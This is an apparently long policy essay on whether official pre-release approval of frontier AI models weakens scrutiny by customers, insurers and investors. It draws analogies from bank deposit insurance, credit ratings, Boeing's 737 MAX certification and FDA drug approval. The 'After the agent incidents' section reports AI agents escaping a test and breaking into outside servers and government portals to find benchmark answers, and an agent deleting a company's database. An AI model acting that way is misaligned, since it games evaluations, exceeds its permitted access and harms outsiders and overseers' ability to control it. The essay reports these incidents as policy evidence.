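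Most of this concerns the customer's own data and whether the model does what the customer needs. An auditor who confirms that a developer restricts access to its databases has not examined whether the developer's model gives sound medical advice. Buyers can therefore read too much into private certificates as well as government approval.

Official approval already matters to federal agencies, which normally need a cloud service to have a security authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP before they use it. Like a SOC 2 report, this authorisation mainly concerns data protection. There appears to be no published evidence that any private business has chosen or rejected a frontier model because of the government's pre-release testing.

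That is unsurprising, since buyers couldn't see the results. A buyer in 2026 was in roughly the same position as someone choosing a restaurant in Los Angeles before 1998. Officials had looked at some of the products, but buyers could see only that the products were on sale. If every model on the market has permission to be there, permission doesn't help a buyer choose between them, and a developer gains no customers by passing easily instead of barely.

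Approval might still reassure buyers, and nobody has measured how much. *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings* (Kim and Martin, 2021) notes that little is known about this even for ordinary consumer ratings. Approval could displace checks mostly at large organisations, because small ones do little checking of their own. Large organisations are also the most likely to find out how narrow the review is, which should limit the danger unless their managers are looking for a reason to spend less on testing.

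Publishing the government's results would probably help buyers, but a single grade would suit AI models less well than restaurants. Diners all want a clean kitchen, but a bank may care most about whether outsiders can trick a model into revealing data, while a hospital may care more about whether it invents facts. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) report on the restaurant study, Leslie similarly said that health insurers' customers want different things, so a standard rating would mean less to them, and that insurers might pursue the best grade even if it rewarded the wrong things. Separate results for each risk would be more useful to AI buyers and would also show them what officials had not tested.

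### After the agent incidents

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a benchmark. By late September OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents had accessed the websites of several American government bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Australia's prime minister revealed that the agents had breached a portal for Medicare statistics, and OpenAI had taken 84 days to notify the agency running it.

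Developers did not obviously lose customers after these disclosures, as they should have if customers punish carelessness. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that both companies had paused some training. A day earlier, the same magazine, Fortune, had reported that the Pentagon was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and to Grok, xAI's model. Investors bought Anthropic's shares in November even though its models had broken into outside organisations.

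None of this shows that customers were indifferent. Large organisations plan such purchases months ahead, so the Pentagon may have decided before it knew of the incidents. Investors value a company on its expected long-term earnings, and they may have disapproved of the break-ins but expected them to cost Anthropic little.

Rising revenue would not show that customers were indifferent to an incident either. Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers that each pay it $1 million a year. After an incident, 100 of them leave in protest, while the other 900 use the service 50 per cent more because the model has improved. Revenue rises from $1 billion to $1.35 billion, which is $150 million less than if the 100 had stayed and increased their use by as much. Demand for AI was growing so fast in 2026 that it could easily have hidden a loss of this size.

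Customers may also have stayed because they had no better alternative. Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed break-ins too, so a company that left OpenAI over its safety record would have struggled to find a large American developer with a clean one. Switching models also takes work, because a business has to rewrite its instructions and test everything again.

A customer can respond to an incident while staying with its AI developer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (August 2026) advised businesses to limit what agents may do on their own, contain failures and prepare to recover from mistakes. A company that follows this advice has become more careful, but it may pay its developer as much as before. Anyone who looked only at revenue would then wrongly conclude that the company didn't care.

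A better test would follow individual customers, as Jin and Leslie followed individual restaurants. Researchers could compare how much customers spend with a developer that has just disclosed an incident and how much similar customers spend with a developer that has not yet disclosed one. They would need billing records, which developers don't publish, and would have to account for new models released at about the same time. Until someone does this, the effect of the incidents on customers remains unknown.

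### When the victims are not customers

Diners have a direct reason to care whether a restaurant's kitchen is clean, because a dirty one could make them ill. AI customers have the same kind of reason to care about a model's safety when the model could harm them. Blaze Media's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data* reports that an agent running on one of Anthropic's models deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company. After a loss like that, a customer can restrict the agent, keep better backups or choose another developer.

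Most of the victims in the incidents of 2026 were outsiders. Hugging Face and the Australian agency suffered break-ins because of how OpenAI trained and tested its models, whether or not they were also OpenAI customers. Some users were also affected. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI found 53 instances of user-supplied images ending up on public image-hosting sites. A ChatGPT customer could respond by changing their data settings, but this would not protect Hugging Face.

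Even well-informed customers will demand too little protection for outsiders. Suppose a safeguard would cost $2 million a year and prevent $10 million of expected harm, of which $9.5 million would fall on people who have never bought the model. The safeguard is clearly worth having, but it would save customers only $500,000 in total, so they wouldn't pay $2 million more for a model that had it. They might even prefer a model without it, because safeguards against misuse sometimes block legitimate requests, such as one from a security firm that wants help testing its own network.

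Customers care more about harm to outsiders when they might have to pay for it. A bank whose AI agent attacked another company could face a lawsuit and bad publicity, so it has a reason to ask how the agent behaves. It has no such reason to worry about what a criminal does with the same model through a different account.

The 2026 review dealt mainly with cyberattacks, which mostly threaten people other than the buyer, so customers were applying little pressure on that risk that approval could weaken. Customers have much stronger reasons to check for bad medical advice, leaked data and deleted files. A buyer who skipped those checks because officials had reviewed the model would get little protection, since the review focused on cyberattacks.

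## How depositors and investors respond to official backing

A bank's depositors are both its customers and its lenders. They can lose their savings if the bank makes bad loans and fails, so they have a stronger reason to check on it than most customers have to check on a supplier. Banks also publish accounts, which economists can use to measure whether depositors respond to risk and whether they stop responding when someone promises to cover their losses.

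### Why depositors stop checking

Depositors can discipline a risky bank by withdrawing their money or demanding more interest. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of deposits, has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, and would repay only half of the deposits if it failed. Depositors lose $1 million a year on average, so they want at least that much extra interest. If the bank switches to riskier loans that raise the chance of failure to 6 per cent, they want at least $3 million. The riskier loans are worth making only if they earn at least $2 million more a year. If the government guarantees the deposits, depositors expect to lose nothing, and the bank can take the extra risk without paying them for it.

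Governments accept this drawback because withdrawals can also ruin sound banks. A bank lends money for years but promises to repay depositors on demand, first come, first served. If depositors expect a rush of withdrawals, each has a reason to withdraw early, and the bank may have to sell its loans at a loss. A credible guarantee removes the reason to join the rush.

Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt (2024), in *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline*, point out that deposit insurance is a guarantee against loss, because it pays out regardless of why the bank failed. They add that market discipline needs people who have an incentive to monitor banks and good information about them. A guarantee takes away the incentive, though official examination could add to the information if officials publish what they find.

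### Insured and uninsured banks side by side

Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states passed laws to insure deposits in state-chartered banks. The banks paid for the insurance through small annual charges, and the states did not guarantee the funds. National banks, which had federal charters, could not join, so savers could often choose between an insured bank and an uninsured one nearby.

Calomiris and Jaremski (2019), in *Stealing Deposits*, measured the effect of deposit insurance by comparing insured banks with national banks in the same states. The figures here come from their 2016 working paper, which followed 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks between 1900 and 1920. It allowed for differences in growth between state and national banks across the region that were unrelated to insurance. By this comparison, insurance raised a bank's deposits by about 31 per cent and its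 loans by about 25 per cent. National banks in the same states lost about 14 per cent of their deposits.

Insured banks also took more risk. They reduced their cash by 3.5 per cent of assets and their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, by 2.6 per cent of assets. National banks in those states increased both.

The study also found that deposits at uninsured state banks grew more slowly if the bank had lent out more of its assets or held more foreclosed property, and faster if it had more capital. At insured banks, those two warning signs made almost no difference, and capital mattered much less. Most of this difference between insured and uninsured banks appeared after 1914, when wartime crop prices gave banks an opportunity to bet on farming.

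Nebraska and South Dakota passed deposit insurance laws in 1909 that didn't take effect. Their state banks gained few extra deposits until working insurance funds began in 1911 and 1916, so depositors seem to have responded to the insurance itself and not to whatever local conditions had produced the laws.

Crop prices collapsed after 1920, and all the insurance funds failed during the decade. Depositors lost money in every state except Texas. They had stopped checking their banks because they relied on insurance that turned out to be worth much less than they thought.

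Some researchers doubt that deposit insurance made banks riskier. Aldunate (2015) compared three pairs of states and found that deposits grew faster with insurance, but found no effect on risk-taking or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute the difference between his results and theirs to his smaller sample, which covered only one year before and one year after each insurance law.

All the banks in the study, insured or not, had a government charter. Depositors at uninsured state banks still watched for risk, so official permission to operate had not removed their reason to be careful. The charter may have made them less careful than they would have been with unchartered banks, but the study can't test this because it included none.

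### Deposit insurance across countries

*Market discipline and deposit insurance* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Huizinga, 2004) found a similar pattern in modern banking. An earlier version, *Market Discipline and Financial Safety Net Design* (1999), used data from 1990 to 1997 to see whether banks with less capital, lower profits or fewer assets they could quickly turn into cash paid more interest the following year. It then compared countries with and without formal deposit insurance.

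Banks in countries with formal insurance paid between 0.46 and 0.67 percentage points less interest. The rates they paid still depended on their liquid assets, but less so. Insurance did not significantly change how rates responded to profits, and one version of the analysis suggested that it made rates more sensitive to capital.

Hardly any country in the sample introduced or abolished insurance during the period, so the study compares countries that may differ in other ways. Savers in countries without formal insurance may still expect the government to rescue their banks. If so, the study compares a formal guarantee with an informal one and probably understates the effect of any guarantee.

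The discipline that remains under a guarantee depends on how much it covers. *The Impact of Explicit Deposit Insurance on Market Discipline*, a study of Bolivia, found that discipline fell significantly when the coverage rate was above 60 per cent and vanished at 100 per cent. Removing a guarantee can restore caution. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt cite research finding that German savings banks cut off credit to their riskiest borrowers after a lawsuit ended the banks' government guarantees in 2001.

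Their review also lists studies that found no increase in risk-taking or bank failures. One reason may be that insurance prevents some failures by stopping runs but encourages others. The evidence that guarantees make depositors less vigilant is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make banks fail more often.

### Credit ratings with legal force

A credit rating is a private agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, with AAA the highest. American regulators began writing these grades into their rules in the 1930s and did so much more from the mid-1970s. A rule might let an insurer hold less capital against a highly rated bond. This makes the grade valuable for a reason unrelated to its accuracy, though the insurer is still unprotected if the borrower fails to pay.

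Suppose an insurer must hold $10 of capital against every $100 of ordinary bonds but only $2 against AAA bonds, and capital costs it 5 percentage points a year more than borrowed money. An AAA rating then saves the insurer 40 cents a year on each $100, or $4 million a year on a $1 billion bond. The insurer will accept a lower interest rate to get that saving, so the borrower, who usually pays the rating agency, gains from an AAA rating even if everyone knows the agency barely examined the bond.

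Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, called such privileges "regulatory licenses". He argued that rating agencies prospered after the mid-1970s, even though in his view their grades had become much less informative, because they had moved from selling information to selling these privileges. He also argued that regulators protected them from competition by approving only a handful of agencies.

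Defenders of the rating agencies point out that highly rated bonds default less often. Between 1900 and 1943, about 10 per cent of debt that Moody's rated Aaa defaulted, compared with more than 40 per cent of debt it rated Ba. Partnoy replies that agencies can keep a good record by correcting their grades after bad news is out. A grade can carry some information and still sell partly because of its legal force.

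There is good evidence that the legal force of credit ratings affects borrowing costs. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a fourth rating agency, Dominion, whose grades investors could already see. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) found that interest rates then moved towards what Dominion's grades implied. A Dominion grade one notch better than the other agencies' lowered a company's borrowing cost by 0.39 percentage points.

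*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models how this affects an agency's effort. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the main mechanism. An agency has 100 bonds to grade, of which 60 are sound, and finding out which would cost $20 million. The issuer of a sound bond will pay $1 million for a grade that investors believe, plus whatever the legal privilege is worth.

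If the privilege is worth $500,000 per bond, the agency makes $70 million by investigating and giving the top grade only to the 60 sound bonds, compared with $50 million by giving it to all 100 without investigating. If the privilege is worth $2 million per bond, the agency makes $160 million by investigating and $200 million by not investigating. It can make the $200 million without fooling investors, because they are buying the privilege.

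Opp and colleagues find that rules favouring high ratings always increase the number of highly rated securities, but can make ratings either more or less informative. The rating agency stops gathering information and inflates its ratings only when the legal advantage of a high rating is large enough.

### Did the rules inflate ratings before 2008?

Before the financial crisis, agencies gave very high grades to many securities built from risky mortgages, and the securities then collapsed. The model helps explain why the grades were so inaccurate. Complex securities cost more to investigate. If the cost in the example doubled, a privilege worth just over $500,000, rather than just over $1 million, would be enough to make the agency stop investigating. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, adds that regulators relied increasingly on ratings during the 2000s even as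 sophisticated investors became more sceptical of them.

The rules that gave ratings legal force can't fully explain the inflated ratings of mortgage securities, because they had existed for decades and also applied to ordinary company bonds, whose ratings held up much better. Banks that created mortgage securities could shop among agencies for the best grade, and the agencies' models underestimated the chance that many mortgages would default together. Either problem could have inflated ratings even without the rules. The rules may also have encouraged banks to shop for top grades by attaching legal privileges to them.

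In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. If ratings had then become more accurate, the case against the rules would be stronger. But Partnoy found that many references remained and that institutions still relied on ratings mechanically, so the change was not a clear test. It is well established that the rules made high grades more valuable, but not how much of the rating inflation they caused.

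The same problem could arise if private organisations approved AI models, which Amodei's proposal would let them do under a government licence. A developer that can't release a model without a pass will pay for one whether or not the test is good. If developers could also choose their tester, a strict tester would lose business to a lenient one. Testers would have much less incentive to be lenient if the regulator assigned them. A government office wouldn't depend on developers' fees, though it might face political pressure.

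### Stress tests

In a stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much a large bank would lose in a severe recession. It began publishing results for individual banks in 2009, which gave investors estimates from officials who had seen the banks' confidential records.

Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found unusually large share price movements and unusually heavy trading when the Federal Reserve published stress test results. They measured the size of price movements in either direction, because good news about one bank can cancel out bad news about another in an average. The effects seemed stronger for riskier banks and those with more debt. The researchers found no evidence that the tests led investors and analysts to produce less information of their own.

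That last result is the opposite of crowding out, at least for gathering information, but it doesn't show that the tests made banks safer. Some of the price movements may have had little to do with risk, because the Federal Reserve used later tests to decide whether banks could pay larger dividends. The 2009 test came with a Treasury promise to provide capital to banks that couldn't raise it, so investors were learning about a guarantee as well as the banks.

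An AI review could inform investors in a similar way if officials published comparable results for each developer. The classified 2026 review gave investors almost no information to trade on.

### When permission starts to look like a guarantee

The strongest evidence in finance that official backing weakens market checks concerns guarantees against loss. When the law attaches a privilege to a rating, investors still bear losses but have a reason to care less about whether the rating is accurate. Permission to operate, by itself, neither protects people from losses nor gives them a reason to care less about accuracy. Silicon Valley Bank had a licence and government supervisors in March 2023, but most of its clients had more than the insured $250,000 in their accounts. When they learned of its losses, they withdrew so much that it failed within two days.

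The government then repaid all the bank's depositors, including those above the limit. People can therefore benefit from a guarantee nobody formally gave them, and if they expect one, they may act as if they had it. Demirgüç-Kunt and Huizinga describe American studies of bank bonds that the government did not insure. Studies of 1983 and 1984 found no link between a bank's risk and the interest on its bonds. A later study found one for 1989 to 1991, when investors had begun to doubt that regulators would fully rescue bondholders. The banks had licences throughout, so the change in expectations explains the difference better than official permission does.

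Official review of AI models in 2026 was closer to permission than to a guarantee, because the government did not promise to repay a developer's lenders or compensate its victims. The June order even imposed a loss on Anthropic by taking its newest models off the market, which a government would be unlikely to do to a company it had promised to protect.

Approval could start to imply a guarantee if a developer became too important to fail. This would be most likely if hospitals, banks and government agencies depended on its models and no competitor could quickly replace them. Officials who had approved the models might share the blame for the developer's collapse, which would give them another reason to arrange a rescue. But a developer could become this important without any approval system, just as a bank's size can make a government unwilling to let it fail.

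In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop the financing of AI chips, then said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other developers would replace any that failed. His argument is convincing while several developers offer similar models. It would be weaker if one developer pulled far ahead, or if something like a sudden loss of funding threatened all of them at once.

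Lenders could become less careful even if a government rescue were uncertain. Suppose a developer has borrowed $50 billion, and a reckless plan would raise its chance of bankruptcy by 2 percentage points a year. If lenders would lose half their money in a bankruptcy, they should charge an extra $500 million a year. If they think there is an 80 per cent chance that the government would repay them in full, they need to charge only $100 million extra.

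Shareholders might stay careful, because a government can rescue a company's lenders and let its shareholders lose everything, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. The effect of an expected rescue would therefore depend on how much a developer borrows. A public promise to pay victims, like the backstops discussed for nuclear accidents, would be more dangerous, because the developer could then expect to lose less from causing harm.

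A government can try to limit such expectations by stating what it will not cover. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt cite a study that found European banks took less risk after their countries introduced formal deposit insurance, apparently because a formal limit made people more likely to believe that the government would not rescue anyone the insurance left out. Congress could similarly state in any approval law that approval is not a guarantee to a developer's investors. This would work only if investors believed it, and the $250,000 limit on deposit insurance did not stop the government from paying Silicon Valley Bank's largest depositors.

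## What approval tests miss and what they reveal

A developer that needs approval to release a model has a reason to work on whatever officials test, and may have less time for everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the same problem in employment, where a worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill basic skills and neglect creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina tried to improve her rating by giving her classes answers to the state test.

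Leaving out risk, an employee in their model divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂, to maximise

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the bonuses for each unit of effort, and C is the employee's cost of total effort. An extra hour of work is equally burdensome on either task, so the employee spends it on the one with the higher bonus. The employer can't pay a bonus for work it can't measure, so a₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first task draws all the effort away from the second. With a fixed wage, the employee has no reason to favour either task and may as well divide the time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure some duties, the weaker the rewards for the others should be.

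An AI review that tests only cyber capability could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers and can't hire more before a release. The expected harm from cyberattacks is $1 billion divided by the number of researchers working to prevent them, and the same formula applies to bad medical advice. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would put 50 researchers on each, for a total expected harm of $40 million. Now suppose officials will approve the model only if expected cyber harm is at most $12.5 million, which takes 80 researchers. The remaining 20 leave expected medical harm at $50 million, so the total rises to $62.5 million.

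In this example the developer is fully liable for both kinds of harm, so keeping liability doesn't prevent the problem. The problem depends on whether the developer can expand its safety staff. If it could hire 30 more people, it would put 80 on cyberattacks and 50 on medical advice, and total expected harm would fall to $32.5 million. An easy test would also avoid the problem, because a developer that already had 50 researchers on cyberattacks could pass without moving anyone. There appears to be no public evidence on whether American developers moved staff to prepare for the 2026 review.

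Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could similarly fund one team to work on the harms that officials test for and another to work on the rest, although its managers could still cut the second team's budget to help the first team pass. Officials could also test for more kinds of harm.

### The software Boeing added to pass a test

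In a case from aircraft certification, work to meet one safety requirement created another danger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted further forward and higher up. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In one certification manoeuvre, the control column did not resist the pilot's pull as smoothly as the rules required.

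Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down. In 2016 Boeing redesigned it to work at lower speeds too, to meet another certification requirement, which covered how the aircraft behaves near a stall.

The MCAS software relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. A false reading set off MCAS again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

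The FAA had good reasons to require smooth handling and safe behaviour near a stall. But Boeing met those requirements with software that could crash the aircraft if one sensor failed, and the certification process did not catch this. AI developers could make a similar mistake, for example by training a model to refuse the dangerous requests in an official test in a way that makes it less reliable at something officials don't check.

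### What the regulator did not know

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, who are supposed to act for the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied reported "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

In June 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. An authorised representative agreed. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have raised costs.

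Boeing had evidence that pilots might struggle with the software. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing cited the test result repeatedly in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

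On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved the redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee's staff could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign when he made the request.

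Boeing replied to the committee that it had told regulators about MCAS many times over several years, by name and as a new system. This is partly right. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had received information about MCAS, but in fragments sent to disconnected groups, so nobody there could easily see what the software might do.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and its guidance did not adequately address new technology in an existing aircraft model. According to The Columbian, FAA engineers began asking detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the MAX entered service. Their managers were still reviewing the resulting report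 when the second aircraft crashed.

The Boeing case shows that a company may withhold information from a regulator when disclosing it would bring extra scrutiny. It is weaker evidence that certification made Boeing less careful overall. Boeing was competing with Airbus for airlines that wanted to save on training, so it would have had some reason to play down MCAS even without the FAA. Nobody can observe how Boeing would have designed the aircraft if it had needed no approval.

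The FAA continued to depend on Boeing even after the crashes drew public attention. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

### What the failure cost Boeing

Regulators grounded the MAX from March 2019 to November 2020. According to Hartford Business Journal's *Boeing’s 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever*, Boeing put its direct costs at about $20 billion. Compensation for airlines made up $8.6 billion of that, and most of the rest was extra production and programme costs.

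The first 11 families to settle reportedly received at least $1.2 million each. At that rate, all 346 deaths would have cost Boeing about $415 million, or 2 per cent of what the grounding cost. Families who later went to trial won much more. Khaleej Times' *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit* (2026) reports an award of $28.45 million in November 2025. Another family won $49.5 million in May 2026, according to KNBA's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million* (2026), and a third won $29 million in August, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). FAA certification did not protect Boeing from these claims. Boeing had already admitted responsibility in the May case, so the jury only had to decide how much it owed.

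Airlines had less success in court. LOT, a Polish airline, accused Boeing of fraud and sued for $250 million in lost income, but a jury found in May 2026 that Boeing was not liable.

Boeing also agreed to pay $1.1 billion in a settlement with the Justice Department, which dropped a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States during the certification. Prosecutors could bring that charge because Boeing had needed the FAA's approval. An approval system can therefore create a penalty for deceiving the regulator, on top of the penalties for causing harm.

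Some customers left. The Saudi airline Flyadeal dropped a commitment to buy up to 50 of the aircraft (Fortune, 2019), and Garuda of Indonesia moved to cancel 49 orders. But The Economist's *Airlines may be underestimating the cost of the 737 MAX groundings* noted that Boeing's shares were still up by almost a fifth for the year. Investors expected most airlines to keep their orders because Airbus had no spare capacity.

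Much of Boeing's financial punishment depended on a regulator's decision, because Boeing owed airlines compensation for aircraft they could not fly after officials grounded them. So a government that can withdraw a product after release can strengthen the pressure from customers, even if its original approval was poor.

### Why these costs did not prevent the crashes

Even heavy penalties do little when managers underestimate a risk, because a company weighs a possible loss by how likely it thinks the loss is. To use invented figures, suppose Boeing's managers had put the chance of a disaster that would cost the company $20 billion at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss would have seemed to be only $2 million, and a $50 million safety improvement would have looked like a waste. If the true chance was 1 in 100, the expected loss was $200 million and the improvement was well worth buying.

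Delay also weakens deterrence. The first of the three jury awards came more than six years after the crash. Boeing rewarded the MAX's chief project engineer much sooner, giving him restricted stock options after the first flight in 2016 for keeping to schedule. Holmstrom and Milgrom worried about this kind of reward, because managers can measure whether a project is on time far more easily than whether it has avoided a rare disaster.

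The threat of lawsuits and lost sales was not enough to prevent the MAX crashes, even though Boeing was rich enough to pay billions and had an obvious interest in avoiding them. This doesn't show that the threat has no effect on aircraft manufacturers. It may have made other aircraft safer, and any accidents it prevented would leave no record.

Shavell found that a safety standard is most valuable when firms underestimate a danger, as Boeing seems to have done. But the FAA had to know about Boeing's mistake to correct it. The agency might have prevented both crashes if an engineer had independently examined what would happen if the sensor failed, but not if an official had checked only whether Boeing had completed the required steps.

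### How approval and lawsuits uncovered drug risks

Approval can also produce information that would not otherwise exist. A company has little commercial reason to run an expensive trial that may show its drug is dangerous or useless. The FDA requires such trials before it approves a drug, and the results help doctors choose treatments and give courts evidence of what the company knew. The trials still miss rare side effects and those that take years to appear.

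In *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (2007), Kesselheim and Avorn examined eight approved drugs whose dangers or marketing had led to lawsuits or government investigations. At the time, the FDA had limited power to make a company collect more data once its drug was on sale, though Congress expanded that power later that year.

In some cases the company had kept the evidence to itself. New York's attorney general found that GlaxoSmithKline had not published trial results linking its antidepressant paroxetine to a higher risk of suicide in adolescents. His lawsuit led the company and other manufacturers to release their data, and the FDA then warned doctors to watch patients for worsening depression. Lawyers suing over the diabetes drug troglitazone drew attention to the way its manufacturer had reported raised liver enzymes in trials. The manufacturer had described them as at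 least three times the normal level, when some patients' levels were more than 20 times normal. Kesselheim and Avorn report that the case made the FDA more alert to how companies present such data.

The troglitazone case shows how approval and lawsuits can support each other. The lawyers got evidence from the clinical trials that they could not have produced themselves, and the FDA learned what to look for from the lawsuit. If approval had blocked the lawsuit, the FDA might have learned this later.

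In another case, the FDA already had the information. It approved the painkiller valdecoxib for three uses in 2001 but rejected it for acute pain. Many doctors were likely to prescribe the drug for pain anyway, but the agency treated the data from the pain trials as a trade secret and refused to publish it, at the manufacturer's request. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had to sue to get most of the safety data. The group said an FDA reviewer had found an excess of serious adverse events, including deaths.

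A duty to report problems can discourage a company from looking for them. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, after doctors linked it to 31 deaths. In 1999 the company had received reports suggesting that the drug was ten times as likely as its competitors to cause a dangerous muscle condition, but it had not processed all of them. A Bayer official wrote that the company had to give the FDA any bad news it asked for, but "if we don't have it, we can't give it to them".

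Litigation can also keep information secret or produce bad information. Eli Lilly settled more than 8,000 lawsuits over the antipsychotic olanzapine for $690 million, on terms that kept the documents secret, including data on how often side effects occurred. Lawsuits based on flawed science drove Bendectin, a widely used and probably safe nausea drug, off the market.

Kesselheim and Avorn chose drugs that had ended up in legal disputes, so their cases can't show how often lawsuits uncover a danger. They also acknowledge that new trials and doctors' experience contributed to the changes. But the documents are good evidence that lawsuits sometimes reveal risks that approval has missed or a regulator has kept secret.

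### Could AI approval produce the same information?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell asked whether government pre-approval could work for frontier models. The answer depends partly on whether officials can demand tests as informative as drug trials.

An AI test may show what a model can do without showing how much harm to expect. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, and any harm usually happens to the participants. A model's worst harms may instead depend on a criminal who uses it months later. Testers can measure whether the model helps people find a flaw in a program, but not how many criminals will try this or how well their targets will defend themselves.

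That would still help an insurer see which models resist misuse better than others. The tests are therefore useful, though their differences from drug trials are a reason to be cautious about what approval means.

### Secret results, passes and full reports

The government's choice of what to publish determines whether anyone else can use its work.

| What officials publish | Insurer | Customer | Judge |
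|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the result is classified | Has nothing to base a premium on | Can't tell what officials tested | May never see the result |
| A pass | Knows that the model met a minimum | Can't compare approved models | Has some evidence of care, but little detail |
| A report of the findings | Can set prices and conditions by risk | Can check the risks that matter to it | Can see what the developer knew before release |

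Suppose an insurer offers $100 million of cover to each of ten developers that have all passed the approval tests. Five have a 1 per cent chance of a full loss each year and five have a 3 per cent chance, but the insurer can't tell which is which. It has to charge each developer $2 million a year to cover its expected losses. If one of the riskier developers becomes as safe as the better group, the average premium falls by only $200,000. If the insurer can read the test findings and tell the two groups apart, that developer's premium falls from $3 million to $1 million.

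Customers and investors can also act on detailed results, as diners did with hygiene grades in Los Angeles and investors did with bank stress tests. If officials published only a pass, they could still list the tests involved, so that customers didn't assume the pass covered more.

A published pass would mostly help the developer in court, while a full report could help either side. If the report recorded that a safeguard had failed in 1 attempt out of 50, a victim could use it to show that the developer knew about the weakness before release. If it recorded no failures, the developer would have a better defence than a pass could provide.

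Attackers could also read a full report, and a developer that expects its test results to appear in court may copy Bayer and avoid finding problems. Officials could run the tests themselves and publish the details of a flaw only after the developer had fixed it. They could also give insurers confidential access to findings still too dangerous to publish. The developer would still have a reason to keep its own research out of the review, so officials would need the power to ask for it.

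According to De Mooy, the US administration reportedly told CAISI, within days of the June 2026 order, to stop publishing its model assessments. She argues that classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. Export-control rules already work roughly this way, because the government has published the strength of encryption they cover while keeping its assessment methods secret.

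De Mooy proposes that each review end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as approval with conditions or a limited release. An insurer or a customer would learn more from conditions than from a pass. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that broke the conditions, and a hospital could check whether they affected how it planned to use the model.

The valdecoxib case suggests that outsiders might have to sue for information even when a regulator has no national security reason to withhold it. A similar suit over a classified AI test would be harder to win, because American courts rarely order the government to release classified information.

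### Models that change after approval

A test result describes one version of a product. Boeing changed its MCAS software in 2016, and the officials who let the company leave it out of the manual were still thinking of the earlier version. AI developers can change their models much more often, and further training may add abilities that a model lacked when officials tested it. De Mooy points out that such training can use too little computing power to trigger a rule based on computing power. She proposes adding a way to detect important changes made after the original training.

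Requiring approval for every change would be impractical and possibly dangerous. A developer that updated its model every two weeks would need 26 reviews a year. If each review took 30 days and officials did them one at a time, they would take 780 days. The developer might also have to wait a month to repair a safeguard that criminals had learned to bypass.

If officials reviewed only important changes, a developer would have the same reason as Boeing to describe a new capability as an addition to an old one. Officials could test a random selection of updated models themselves, so that a developer that mislabelled a change would risk being caught.

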